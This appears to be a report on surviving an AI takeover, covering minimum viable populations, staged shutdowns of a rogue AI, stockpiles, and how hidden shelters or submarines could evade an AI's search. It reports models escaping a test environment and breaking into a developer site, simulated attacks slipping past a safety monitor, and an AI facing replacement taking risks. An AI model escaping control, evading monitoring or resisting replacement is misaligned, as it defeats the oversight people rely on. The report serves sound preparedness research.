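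The genetic limit is not sharp, because a smaller population would suffer more from inherited disease but might still grow. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, some 10 million people who descend from about 350 individuals living 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic disorders, but their numbers have grown rapidly.

Hunger, accidents and bad luck set a much higher bar than genetics, as Rodriguez's estimates show when set beside the other thresholds:

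| Survivors | Share of 8 billion | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Rodriguez thinks extinction "fairly unlikely", even with a damaged climate |
| 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Rodriguez puts extinction below 50 per cent |
| 8,000 | 1 in a million | Rodriguez puts extinction above 50 per cent |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million | The tournament counted anything lower as extinction |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 80 million to 1 in 8 million | Rodriguez's genetic minimum |

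Rodriguez thinks 8,000 survivors would more likely than not die out, even though that is at least eight times the genetic minimum. They would probably live in scattered bands, and many would not know how to feed themselves where they were. Numbers and equipment don't make up for that lack of knowledge. The Franklin expedition to the Arctic had more than 100 fit, well-supplied men, and they died slowly in a region where the Inuit had hunted for thousands of years.

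A refuge could improve the odds at this level. A thousand people in one place, with food, seeds and practice in using them, might do better than 8,000 strangers spread over several continents. But one fire, epidemic or mutiny could kill them all, whereas scattered groups rarely die out together. Rodriguez illustrates the advantage of separate groups with 8 million survivors divided into 800 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000.

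Assuming that groups survive or die independently is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics, but not for an AI that searches for survivors. A search method that finds one hidden group will probably find others. If there is a one in ten chance that an AI can find and kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least one in ten, however many groups there are. Several small refuges of different kinds would be safer than one large one, but the gain would be much smaller than Rodriguez's calculation suggests.

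All these thresholds are for the survival of the species, and Rodriguez deliberately leaves aside whether survivors would stagnate for centuries. A technically capable society needs many specialists, so a partial recovery must require far more people than repopulation does. A refuge large enough to prevent extinction could therefore still be far too small for a partial recovery. The RAND researchers add that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster and might die out even if it was viable at first.

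### Evidence that would decide between the two views

The most useful evidence would be about how far machines can manage without people, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. If robots began to run mines, power stations and chip factories entirely, including repairs, RAND's fourth obstacle would disappear and the industrial expansion that Soares fears would become possible. Governments and companies could track this now in each industry.

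Researchers could also test whether an AI's slight concern for people survives further training and greater ability. Results from present models would be suggestive at best, because the argument is about far more capable systems. The gap between the strongest AI and its nearest rivals also matters to Buterin's argument, since a narrow gap gives defenders a chance to keep up.

The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, but the results probably won't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust, unless short-run accuracy turns out to be more closely linked to long-run judgement than it has been so far.

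## The view that recovery plans make a forceful response possible

Gruetzemacher argues for preparing for a scenario in which people could still contain an AI before it completes a takeover, but the shutdown might wreck much of the economy and kill many people. On this view, the most useful preparations are those that would let a society survive the shutdown.

### Three levels of shutdown

Gruetzemacher plans containment only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Some of these are accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Accidents call for circuit-breakers that trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading halts stock exchanges use during a crash. In adversarial cases, where an AI works against the people trying to stop it, leaders would order increasingly severe measures and keep each one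 in force until they were sure the AI was gone.

| Class | What people turn off | Harm from the shutdown itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Small and local |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, robots | Shortages, and possibly a breakdown of supply chains |
| 2 | Power and industrial production across whole regions | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

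Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for when people were about to lose power over their future, and would require approval at the highest political level.

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" for two things. One is keeping an AI stoppable. Power stations could have physical off switches that no software can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their permission to run. Such measures might make a shutdown possible, though still damaging, where it would otherwise be impossible. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also work against one directed by a rogue state. The other kind of resilience is making the shutdown survivable, with food reserves, medicines and backup power.

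Keeping an AI shut down can conflict with recovering quickly. Gruetzemacher suggests that restarting a power station should require two people to prove their identity in person, so that an AI could not restore its own electricity. The same rule would slow recovery if one of those people had died or could not get to work.

### Why a survivable shutdown is easier to order

Under Gruetzemacher's rule, leaders should use a class of containment once the AI threatens to do about as much damage as the containment would. If preparation makes a shutdown less damaging, leaders can justify it earlier.

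Suppose that an AI will kill all 8 billion people with probability *p* unless someone stops it, that a shutdown would stop it with probability *e*, and that the shutdown itself would kill *D* people. Ordering the shutdown then saves lives on average if, roughly,

*p* × *e* × 8 billion > *D*

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Deaths from the shutdown | Chance that it works | Risk needed to justify it |
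|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 50% | 10% |
| 40 million | 50% | 1% |
| 400 million | 5% | 100% |
| 40 million | 5% | 10% |

If preparation cut the deaths from a shutdown tenfold, leaders could act on a warning ten times weaker. But the decision depends just as much on the chance that the shutdown works, which stored food does not raise.

Weak warnings are also usually false. Leaders who ordered a shutdown whenever the risk reached 1 per cent would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and each mistake would kill 40 million people. Governments seem unlikely to accept that. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but doubts that anyone could become that confident quickly. The argument is therefore more convincing for Class 1, where a false alarm would do much less harm and preparation might make the harm tolerable.

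### What the available tools would destroy

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three tools that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded in space. It could do enormous damage to electricity grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the data centres might survive, since ordinary building materials weaken the pulse. Vermeer doubts that this option is workable.

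Shutting down the internet would interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the systems that run factories and utilities. A complete shutdown is probably impossible because the internet has so many alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

Specialised AI programs that hunted the runaway system, or used up the computing power it needed, would do the least physical damage. But they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

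Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable. They therefore belong closer to the bottom two rows of the table above than to the top two. This conclusion also weakens the case for enduring a global shutdown. Vermeer did not assess more local measures, such as cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, but thinks they would probably be better where people know what to target. Vermeer expects an internet shutdown to do massive economic harm if nobody has prepared, which supports Gruetzemacher's argument for preparing.

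### What would fail first

If networks were turned off while the power stayed on, farms and factories could still run, but wholesalers could not place orders and shops could not take card payments. Gruetzemacher expects severe supply shocks within days, and possibly a complete breakdown. The most useful preparations would be cheap: cash, printed lists of suppliers, radios, and an agreement that each warehouse would keep sending its customers what it had sent the week before.

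Without power, people on life-support equipment would be in danger as soon as the batteries ran down. Water supplies would fail when the pumps ran out of backup fuel, and so would sewage works. Food and medicines that need refrigeration would start to spoil within days. Insulin keeps for only about a month at room temperature. Gruetzemacher adds that losing natural gas in midwinter could be especially dangerous in cold countries.

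Some of these needs are much easier to store for than others. About 0.6 kilograms of dry grain a day gives a person some 2,100 kilocalories. For a country of 70 million people, a 90-day reserve would be

0.6 kg × 90 × 70 million ≈ 3.8 million tonnes

A government could store that much grain. Drinking water for the same people, at three litres a day, would weigh about 19 million tonnes, not counting water for cooking and washing. A water reserve therefore has to consist mostly of generators and fuel at pumping stations. Medicines are light but expire, so pharmacies and hospitals would need to hold larger stocks and use the oldest first.

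Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed everyone after a disaster that destroys crops or blocks out the sun, and how losing infrastructure to cyberattacks would affect the food trade. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on this work. The cyberattack research applies fairly directly to an emergency shutdown. Work on growing food without sunlight is less relevant, because a shutdown would cause shortages of fuel, fertiliser and transport, not sunlight.

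Experience of storms and ordinary blackouts is also an imperfect guide. After a storm, repair crews and supplies arrive from places that still have power, but a shutdown across many countries might leave nobody to send them. The length of the emergency would also be unknown, because leaders are supposed to keep the power off until the AI is gone, so 90 days of grain might not be enough. Reserves give people time to restart production, but restarting it also requires machinery and spare parts.

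The argument depends on how many people a Class 2 shutdown would kill and how many lives these reserves would save, but Gruetzemacher estimates neither.

### Whether leaders would act in time

In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND describe four exercises that come close to testing this view. They asked 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials, to play the president's senior security advisers for two hours. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

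Harm from a shutdown was only one reason the players held back. Until they knew who was responsible for the attack, they could not choose between incompatible responses. They wanted to prepare for war with China if China had launched it, but wanted China's help if an AI had. They also doubted that the United States could carry out a broad shutdown. The prospect of further attacks, however, made them more willing to take disruptive steps.

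The exercises do support part of Gruetzemacher's argument. Players were unsure what their emergency measures would do to society and asked for estimates. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. But a country with ample food stores would still have been unsure who was attacking it and lacked the means to respond. The players knew that nobody would die if they chose badly, so real leaders might well be more cautious.

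A 2026 incident also showed how long detection can take. OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI then began requiring staff to pause any activity that sets off an automated monitor's alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, as Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

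Stopping is therefore the default, which is a sensible answer to hesitation, but it still depends on the monitor detecting something. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

A company can pause an AI agent by mistake without doing much harm, but a government could hardly take the same risk with a national grid. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers unsuitable for most Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm would be so harmful. Food and backup power would reduce the harm, but probably not by enough to let a machine make the decision. Automatic network shutdowns seem more realistic, provided hospitals and food suppliers have practised working offline.

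### Whether resilience would deter an AI

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. If a shutdown would starve the country, an AI might reasonably expect leaders never to order one. If the country had food and backup power, the threat of a shutdown would be more believable and the AI would be less likely to succeed.

This argument can still hold if an AI is able to read the plans, since a threat can deter only an opponent that knows about it. But publishing details could help the AI. A government that disclosed the size of its grain reserve, for example, would also reveal how long the AI would have to hold out. The government could announce that it was ready and rehearse in public while keeping quantities and locations secret, though an AI with access to purchasing and shipping records might work them out anyway.

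Deterrence also works only if the AI has something to lose. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks. For such a system, even a small chance of success could be better than waiting. An AI with more time might put off its attempt until it depended less on power and equipment that people control. Buterin's hope that better defences against disease would discourage an attack has the same weakness, because both arguments work only while an AI is vulnerable.

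Nuclear deterrence, the obvious precedent, worked on governments that had cities and populations to protect, but nobody knows what an AI would count as a loss. Deterrence also can't prevent accidental losses of control, because they don't result from a decision. It may be a side effect of resilience, but a government should not count on it when deciding how much food to store.

### What governments had planned by late 2026

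Britain has a plan for emergencies of every kind. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a July progress report from the Cabinet Office, describes a system in which each serious risk has a lead department that must arrange planning, response and recovery. It discusses AI mainly as a threat to jobs, the economy and public trust, alongside growing cyberattacks. But people without water need the same help whatever caused the failure, so much of this system could be used after an AI shutdown.

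However, parts of it would fail if the mobile networks and the internet were shut down. During the storms of January 2026, the Cabinet Office sent emergency alerts to the mobile phones of about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, and it is building a public preparedness campaign around a government website.

According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, China was the only country with a national plan for AI emergencies when the article appeared, some time after December 2025. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and its national guidelines set out levels of severity and a four-phase response. Australia had chosen to rely on its general crisis framework. The article argues that under that framework, officials might treat a runaway AI as an ordinary cyberattack and call in the wrong people.

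The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping society withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher finds it unclear whether its plans could cope with losing critical infrastructure nationwide. New proposals deal mostly with stopping AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in 2026, would require leading companies to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals for emergency powers in California and Congress on 23 November, none of them yet law. By late 2026, governments had general recovery plans and some plans or bills for stopping an AI, but there was little public sign of a plan that combined the two.

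National plans alone would not be enough, because an AI spread across many countries would require a response in all of them. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance, since leaders in a crisis have no time to negotiate them. These agreements would need to cover food and medicine as well as the shutdown order. If one government used any of the global tools Vermeer describes without the others, much of the harm would fall on countries that had neither agreed to the shutdown nor stored anything to survive it.

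## Can a hidden shelter stay hidden from an AI?

Hiding matters only if an AI searches for survivors. A shelter on land would stay hidden only if a hundred people could live underground for years without leaving traces that the AI could follow.

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose the most demanding design in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They aim for "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface. Their ideal refuge would be secret, self-sufficient and always occupied, and would hold seeds, tools and a library. But like Jebari, they want secrecy mainly as protection from other survivors.

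Most evidence about finding underground sites comes from American military intelligence. The same physics would apply to an AI's search, but American agencies usually had to work secretly and from a distance, while an AI that had taken over could land equipment anywhere and drill.

### Traces of construction

Building a shelter leaves a trail of permits, invoices and payrolls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how inspectors might find secret data centres, the smallest of which use about as much power as a refuge. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A shelter's generators, pumps and tinned food would be harder to trace, because they come from thousands of suppliers and have many other uses. A builder could also buy them slowly through ordinary companies. But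 an AI that could read all the records together might still notice suspicious patterns, such as a small mining company that bought air filters but never sold any ore.

False paperwork also has to match satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that images of two data centres contradicted official construction timelines, permits and company announcements.

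Digging a shelter produces waste rock. A compact shelter for 100 people might have a volume of 4,200 cubic metres, or 42 cubic metres per person. The Boston water tunnel that Sepp (2000) uses as an example in *Deeply Buried Facilities* produced far more rock, about 650,000 cubic metres. Sepp notes that a long entrance tunnel makes a site harder to locate. If the tunnel is 2.4 kilometres long, the shelter could be anywhere in the 19 square kilometres around the entrance. But a tunnel that long, and wide enough for construction vehicles, would itself produce some 45,000 cubic metres of rock, over ten times as much as the shelter. Converting an abandoned mine avoids most of this digging.

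The ground above a new tunnel can also sink. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Abarbanel, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a study by scientists who advise the US government, describes a British tunnel 4.25 metres wide under 13 metres of clay. The surface had sunk 2.2 centimetres after 23 days and 8 centimetres after 504 days. Satellite radar can measure movements of a few centimetres by comparing images from before and after. Builders can largely avoid the problem by tunnelling deep into solid rock.

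### Signs of people living underground

Warm air from a vent makes the background shimmer. Abarbanel and colleagues calculate that an observer on the ground three kilometres away could detect this with a lens six centimetres wide. The shimmer would be very difficult to detect from overhead, because the ground is too close behind the warm air. Satellites can look for the heat itself instead. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company SatVu offers thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, by day and night, and plans up to 20 passes a day.

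Sepp suggests mixing the exhaust with cool air, insulating the parts nearest the surface and putting heaters in fake vents elsewhere. But a measure that hides the site from one sensor may expose it to another. Sepp gives the example of a grid of lights that could make a site match its surroundings in one kind of satellite image but be obvious in a sharp black-and-white photograph taken from an angle.

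Machinery and tunnels give off other signals. The table lists the ranges Abarbanel and colleagues reported in 1999, so today's sensors may do better.

| Trace | Published sensitivity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Power cables | Airborne magnetic sensors detect lines up to 40 km away, or under 100 m of earth | Generate power inside |
| Vibration | Ground microphones work within about 200–600 m in rock, or 20–60 m in soil | Soft mountings under machines |
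| Magnetic fields from motors | Possibly detectable at about 1 km | Metal shielding |
| Distortion of low-frequency radio waves | Detectors 4 m apart located a tunnel 2.5 m wide and 25 m down | Chicken wire on the ground above |
| Weaker gravity over a hollow | An aircraft 100 m up could detect a tunnel 10 m wide and 45 m down | Narrower tunnels, greater depth |

Nobody can shield a hollow from a gravity sensor, but enough distance will hide it. By the same formula, the instrument in the last row could not detect a tunnel five metres wide from more than about 70 metres away, so it would miss narrow tunnels 100 metres down even from the ground directly above. Vibration sensors have such short ranges in rock that an AI would need some 300 million of them, each covering half a square kilometre, to monitor the ground beneath all the world's land.

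The occupants can easily avoid transmitting by radio, since they can listen to outside broadcasts without replying. Hiding an antenna is less reliable. *Underground Facilities* (Richelson, 2012) recounts how American analysts used overhead photographs to identify Soviet and Polish radio antennas that retracted into concrete.

Supply trips can be rare if people stock the shelter before sealing it. A year's dry food for 100 people weighs about 22 tonnes, roughly one lorry load. Fuel is a much bigger problem. A diesel generator supplying 90 kilowatts would burn more than 200,000 litres a year, and satellites passing over frequently could detect regular tanker deliveries. The generator's engine would also need air and an exhaust.

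People who know about the shelter could also reveal it. Jebari's proposal to draft about 150 occupants a year would create roughly 3,000 former occupants in two decades, all of whom could say where they had been. A permanent crew would be safer, but if each of 200 insiders had a one in a thousand chance of revealing the site in any year, the secret would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Careful selection could improve those odds, and builders can divide the work so that few contractors know its purpose.

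### How much heat a hundred people produce

A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat, so 100 people give off about 10 kilowatts. Lighting, ventilation, cooking, refrigeration and water treatment might together use another 900 watts per person. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so a shelter where 100 people live on stored food would give off about 100 kilowatts in total.

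Growing food under lamps takes far more. The crops have to supply 100 watts of food energy per person. If the lamps and plants together turn 1 per cent of the electricity into food, which would be a good result for indoor staple crops, the power needed is

100 people × 100 W ÷ 0.01 = 1,000,000 W, or 1 megawatt

Baum and colleagues suggest making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy but might taste worse.

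Both totals assume that electricity arrives by cable. A diesel generator or small reactor inside the shelter would turn only about a third of its heat into electricity, which would roughly triple the heat the shelter has to get rid of. The builders would have to choose between a cable that magnetic sensors can find and a shelter that gives off much more heat.

On a calm night, the ground loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for every degree it warms, about half by radiation and half to the air. If the heat reaches the surface evenly, the warming in degrees is therefore roughly the heat in watts per square metre divided by 10.

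| Heat from the shelter | Spread over a hectare | Spread over a square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 1 °C | 0.01 °C |
| 1 MW | 10 °C | 0.1 °C |

Thermal satellites have usually had a resolution of 60 to 100 metres, according to NASA (2026), so one pixel covers up to a hectare. The next generation will improve this to 50 or 60 metres and pass over every one to three days. Good instruments can measure temperature differences of about 0.1 °C, but neighbouring patches of soil, rock and vegetation often differ by several degrees.

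If a shelter warmed a hectare of ground by ten degrees, the patch would stand out in a single thermal image, and in winter the snow on it would melt. Warming of one degree is measurable, but it would look like a patch of darker soil unless the searcher compared many nights or had images from before the shelter existed. A tenth of a degree would be at the limit of the instruments, and a hundredth would be invisible. The occupants could therefore greatly reduce the risk of being found by eating stored food and spreading their heat over a wide area.

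### Where the heat could go

Those temperatures apply only once the heat has reached the surface. Heat moves through rock by conduction, and the time this takes grows with the square of the distance. From a depth *d*, heat takes roughly *d*² ÷ *α* to reach the surface, where *α*, the rate at which heat spreads through rock, is about one millionth of a square metre per second.

- For 30 metres, 900 ÷ 0.000001 = 900 million seconds, or about 29 years.
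- For 100 metres, 10,000 ÷ 0.000001 = 10 billion seconds, or about 320 years.

Only traces of the heat from a shelter 100 metres down would reach the surface within its occupants' lifetimes. But the rock would also trap heat around the shelter. In a compact spherical shelter, 100 kilowatts of heat would warm the walls by 25 °C in about a week and by 50 °C in a month. If the same volume were stretched into a tunnel five metres wide and over 200 metres long, the walls would take about a year to warm by 35 °C. Either shelter would become unlivable without cooling.

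Engineers had to deal with waste heat when they planned an underground base for nuclear missiles. *Life Support System for a Physically Isolated Underground Habitat* (Sribnik, Augusti and Glastris, 1990) describes their life support design for a crew of 100 to 600. A spacecraft can radiate its heat away and a submarine can pass it to the sea, but an underground crew has to push it into rock or use it to melt or evaporate something. The engineers built a trial habitat and ran it with people inside, which confirmed that the systems worked together. This shows that a crew that size can live underground, but the test did not examine whether anyone could find them.

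Baum and colleagues consider sending the heat to the surface, into the surrounding rock, into groundwater or into ice. Some of these options are much more visible than others.

Releasing heat into the **air** is the easiest method to detect. Removing 100 kilowatts with air that leaves 10 °C warmer than it entered takes about eight cubic metres of air a second, about eight times what 100 people need to breathe. Diluting the exhaust until it is only 2 °C warmer takes about 40 cubic metres a second, which requires bigger openings and louder fans.

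A network of pipes could spread the heat through far more rock than the shelter's walls touch. A cube of rock about 110 metres on each side could absorb 100 kilowatts for ten years while warming by only 10 °C. Spreading the heat through it might take 120 boreholes spaced 10 metres apart. For comparison, NREL, an American energy laboratory, modelled 40 boreholes, each 91 metres deep, to store heat for buildings in a cold climate. Drilling 120 holes from inside a shelter would be expensive but possible, and a deep shelter with stored food could then go about a decade without venting its heat. A shelter with an indoor farm would need ten times as much rock.

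**Water** hides heat best. A megawatt would warm a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second by only about 0.02 °C. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that heat would probably reveal computers on the seabed only in very shallow or calm water. It suggests that underwater microphones could be more useful for detecting them, and a shelter's pumps would make noise too. Flowing groundwater would also carry heat away, though the water might emerge as a suspiciously warm spring.

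Melting **ice** absorbs a lot of heat, but 100 kilowatts would melt about 26 tonnes a day, so this method suits a shelter inside a glacier better than one that has to store its own ice.

Heat is therefore a strong reason not to grow food underground for years, but a weaker reason not to use a deep shelter with stored food, especially one beside a river.

### How long a search would take

Suppose an AI has a million drones, each flying at 50 kilometres an hour and scanning a strip 200 metres wide. Each would cover 10 square kilometres an hour. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so the search would take

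149 million ÷ (1 million × 10) ≈ 15 hours

Stops to recharge might stretch this to a few days. One drone would need less than two hours to cover the area in which Sepp's long entrance tunnel would hide a shelter.

A drone could fly over a shelter without detecting it. Cheap drones would probably carry uncooled thermal cameras, which can be less sensitive than cooled ones, according to eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*. Caves, springs, old mines and animals would also cause false alarms. If there were one false alarm for every 100 square kilometres, the AI would have about 1.5 million places to check. That would be too many for human investigators, but it is fewer than two per drone.

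Repeated searches help only if each gives a fresh chance of finding the shelter. If that chance is 10 per cent per pass, 30 passes over about 19 days would find it with 96 per cent probability (1 − 0.9³⁰). But if the shelter gives off no detectable heat, a thermal camera will miss it on every pass. The number of kinds of sensor the drones carry then matters more than the number of drones.

Current searches for data centres show that small sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre fits in a 12-metre container and can use the kind of air conditioner found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity.

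A shelter under a city warehouse might therefore be safer than one under a remote mountain, at least while the city is working. After a collapse, the neighbouring buildings would go cold, and a basement still using 100 kilowatts could be the warmest place for miles. A remote shelter would lose less protection because it didn't rely on neighbours' heat to hide its own.

### Sites that searchers found or missed

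South Korean and American forces spent decades looking for North Korean tunnels under the Korean demilitarised zone. Abarbanel and colleagues report that hundreds of people took part, using drilling rigs, seismic sensors and aerial photographs. The searchers found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990, although defectors indicated that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the end of the 1970s. North Korean soldiers had fired artillery to cover the sound of blasting. The searchers succeeded mainly because of defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and used their instruments mostly to locate tunnels they had already heard about.

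This is the best historical evidence that a shelter could stay hidden, because the searchers could work on the ground and knew roughly where to look. But they couldn't read North Korea's files, and they drilled from only one side of the border. An AI might get the equivalent of a defector's testimony from old emails or the location history of a builder's phone.

In other cases, photographs were enough to raise suspicion. During the Second World War, British analysts found signs of an underground jet-fighter factory at Kahla, Germany. In the 1990s, satellites photographed Libya's work on an underground chemical weapons plant at Tarhunah, according to Richelson. Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) describes an American intelligence report from October 1984 that identified a military command centre beneath a mountain just west of Beijing. All three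 were large state projects, much easier to notice than a shelter for 100 people.

Some big sites escape notice for years. The US Congress's bunker under the Greenbrier hotel stayed secret for about three decades. The National Academies' *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets* reports that American intelligence knew of about 10,000 protected sites in potential adversaries' territory, roughly 2,000 of them with a major strategic purpose. The number of known strategic sites was growing by about 10 per cent a year, mostly through the discovery of existing sites rather than new construction. That implies analysts were discovering roughly 100 to 200 sites a year, but the number they still hadn't found is unknown.

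### Secrecy before and after a takeover

Before a takeover, a shelter's builders are hiding from companies, journalists and foreign governments, and perhaps from AI systems with limited access to data. None of these is likely to search the whole world for a shelter. But mistakes at this stage are permanent, because a later searcher can check old records. The Pulitzer Center describes how 25 years of satellite images reveal the heat around one data centre in Uruguay. An AI could use a similar archive to look for roads, waste rock and warm ground that appeared years before it took over.

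The most important precautions therefore come early. Builders could use an existing mine or cellar, keep plans on paper and give the site a believable ordinary purpose. East Germany's secret police disguised a bunker near Leipzig as a holiday camp for water-company workers. Builders today would also have to avoid using AI models, since an engineer who asked one to check the ventilation plans might leave a copy of them on a company's servers.

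After a takeover, the occupants can switch off machines, stay inside and stay off the radio, but they can't delete old photographs or get back old invoices. Decoys would help against a searcher with few drones, but they would probably use up more of the builders' resources than the AI's if it had a million.

Early secrecy also conflicts with a refuge's other needs. Baum and colleagues want people to be able to reach the refuge if they are not already inside, and want the occupants to monitor the outside world. A government that paid for a secret site would find it hard to let the public inspect the spending or choose who got in. A small private group could avoid some of these conflicts, but it would have fewer skills and less equipment.

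### Being harmless instead of hidden

An AI that was not trying to kill everyone might still look for people able to build the rival AI that Soares describes. Hiding could then make matters worse, because from outside the AI might be unable to tell a refuge from a rival's computers. A sealed site using 100 kilowatts draws as much power as a hidden data centre with 100 advanced AI chips, and an indoor farm using a megawatt draws as much as a data centre with 1,000. The simplest way for the AI to remove the doubt would be to break in or destroy the site.

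A farming village with no computers would be easy to inspect and would pose little danger to an AI. If the AI worried only about rivals, living openly in such a village would probably be safer than hiding. Living openly would not protect people from an AI that needed their land or wanted everyone dead. Hiding might at least delay an AI that wanted everyone dead.

A refuge that stays harmless also loses much of its purpose, because the skills and equipment that help recovery are the ones most likely to look threatening to an AI. One compromise is for people to live openly and simply while their equipment stays sealed and unpowered at an unoccupied site elsewhere. An unpowered store gives off no heat and needs no deliveries, so it would be much easier to hide than a hundred people. But if the AI found the store, the people might no longer seem harmless.

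### A search for mock shelters

Researchers could test much of this without building a real refuge. They could put heaters, fans and pumps in disused mines across a region of perhaps 10,000 square kilometres, with some sites producing 100 kilowatts and others a megawatt. A red team (a group that plays the attacker) would then search for these mock shelters with AI agents, satellite archives, drones and a realistic set of purchase records. The region should also contain ordinary mines and farms, and the team should search a second region with no mock shelters, so that researchers could count false alarms.

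The most informative test would give some searchers only drones and other physical sensors, others only records, and a third group both. If the searchers with only records found most sites within days and those with only sensors found few, builders would know to spend money on early secrecy before cooling systems. Repeating the search with the shelters' machines switched off would show how much shutting them down helps a shelter stay hidden.

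Finding the mock shelters would be stronger evidence than failing to find them. If today's AI systems could find them, more capable ones almost certainly could too. If they missed all ten in a trial, the true chance of finding such a site could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a future AI might use untested methods. Publishing the results would also create an information hazard, because a list of the shelters that searchers missed, and why, would help any later AI looking for real ones.

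## Submarines, remote islands and polar stations as refuges

Submarines, remote islands and polar stations already isolate people, and the people on them are used to living there. Using them as refuges would avoid many of the problems of a secret shelter, because nobody would have to dig a tunnel or invent a false purpose for the site. However, the locations of islands and stations are known, and only submarines are built to hide.

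### What limits a submarine's endurance

An American Ohio-class missile submarine carries about 155 people. Its reactor can run for 15 to 20 years without refueling, and the submarine makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater. Food runs out much sooner. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, put the longest known stay under water at about three months.

A submarine needs a port for maintenance. Salt water corrodes the hull, barnacles and seaweed grow on it, and some broken parts can only be replaced in a dock. Turchin and Green think a submarine could last about five years at most without an overhaul.

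A submarine crew would have trouble founding a settlement, since most are men and few are likely to have farmed. In 2016 the US Navy selected 50 women to join Ohio-class crews, which would have put only a few on each boat. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any moment. With 100 people on each, they would carry 3,500 to 7,000 people, well above most estimates of the smallest genetically viable population. But far too few of them would be women, and the boats would have no safe way to find one another.

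### Turchin and Green's refitted submarines

The cheapest improvement would be to change the crews and cargo of existing submarines. Turchin and Green think navies could create 20 to 60 basic refuges without interrupting their patrols if half of each crew were women and the boats also carried seeds, books and a few tonnes of survival equipment. They also describe much more ambitious versions.

| Option | People | Time without outside support | Cost |
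|---|---|---|---|
| Existing submarines with mixed crews, seeds and books | About 1,000 in total | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One retired submarine, rebuilt | 100–300 | 6 months | $100 million–1 billion |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| Ten such submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |
| Ten such submarines, each with a prepared island port | 2,000–5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

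These are rough figures from 2017, and some look too low. Turchin and Green give $6 billion as the price of the US Navy's next missile submarine, three times their estimate for a new refuge. A refuge would need no missiles, but it would need more storage and spare parts.

The six months for a rebuilt submarine may be too cautious, at least for food. An Ohio-class boat carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each. If supplies replaced the missiles, and each person used 5 kilograms a day, they would last

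24 × 59,000 kg ÷ (155 × 5 kg) ≈ 1,827 days, or five years

The same weight of dry rice, at 600 grams per person a day, would feed the crew for over 40 years, much longer than the boat would last.

Turchin and Green propose painting the refitted submarine yellow, giving it an international crew and having it send out a constant sound signal, so that nobody mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off in an emergency, but after a loss of control to AI, the AI might record the submarine's location before the crew knew they needed to do so.

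The AI disaster they have in mind is the same drone attack that they think islanders might outlast. A submarine in deep water could wait out the attack if its food lasted long enough. They don't claim that submarines would protect people from every AI, and they call a malicious superintelligence "always" an overkill catastrophe.

### Will better sensors find submarines?

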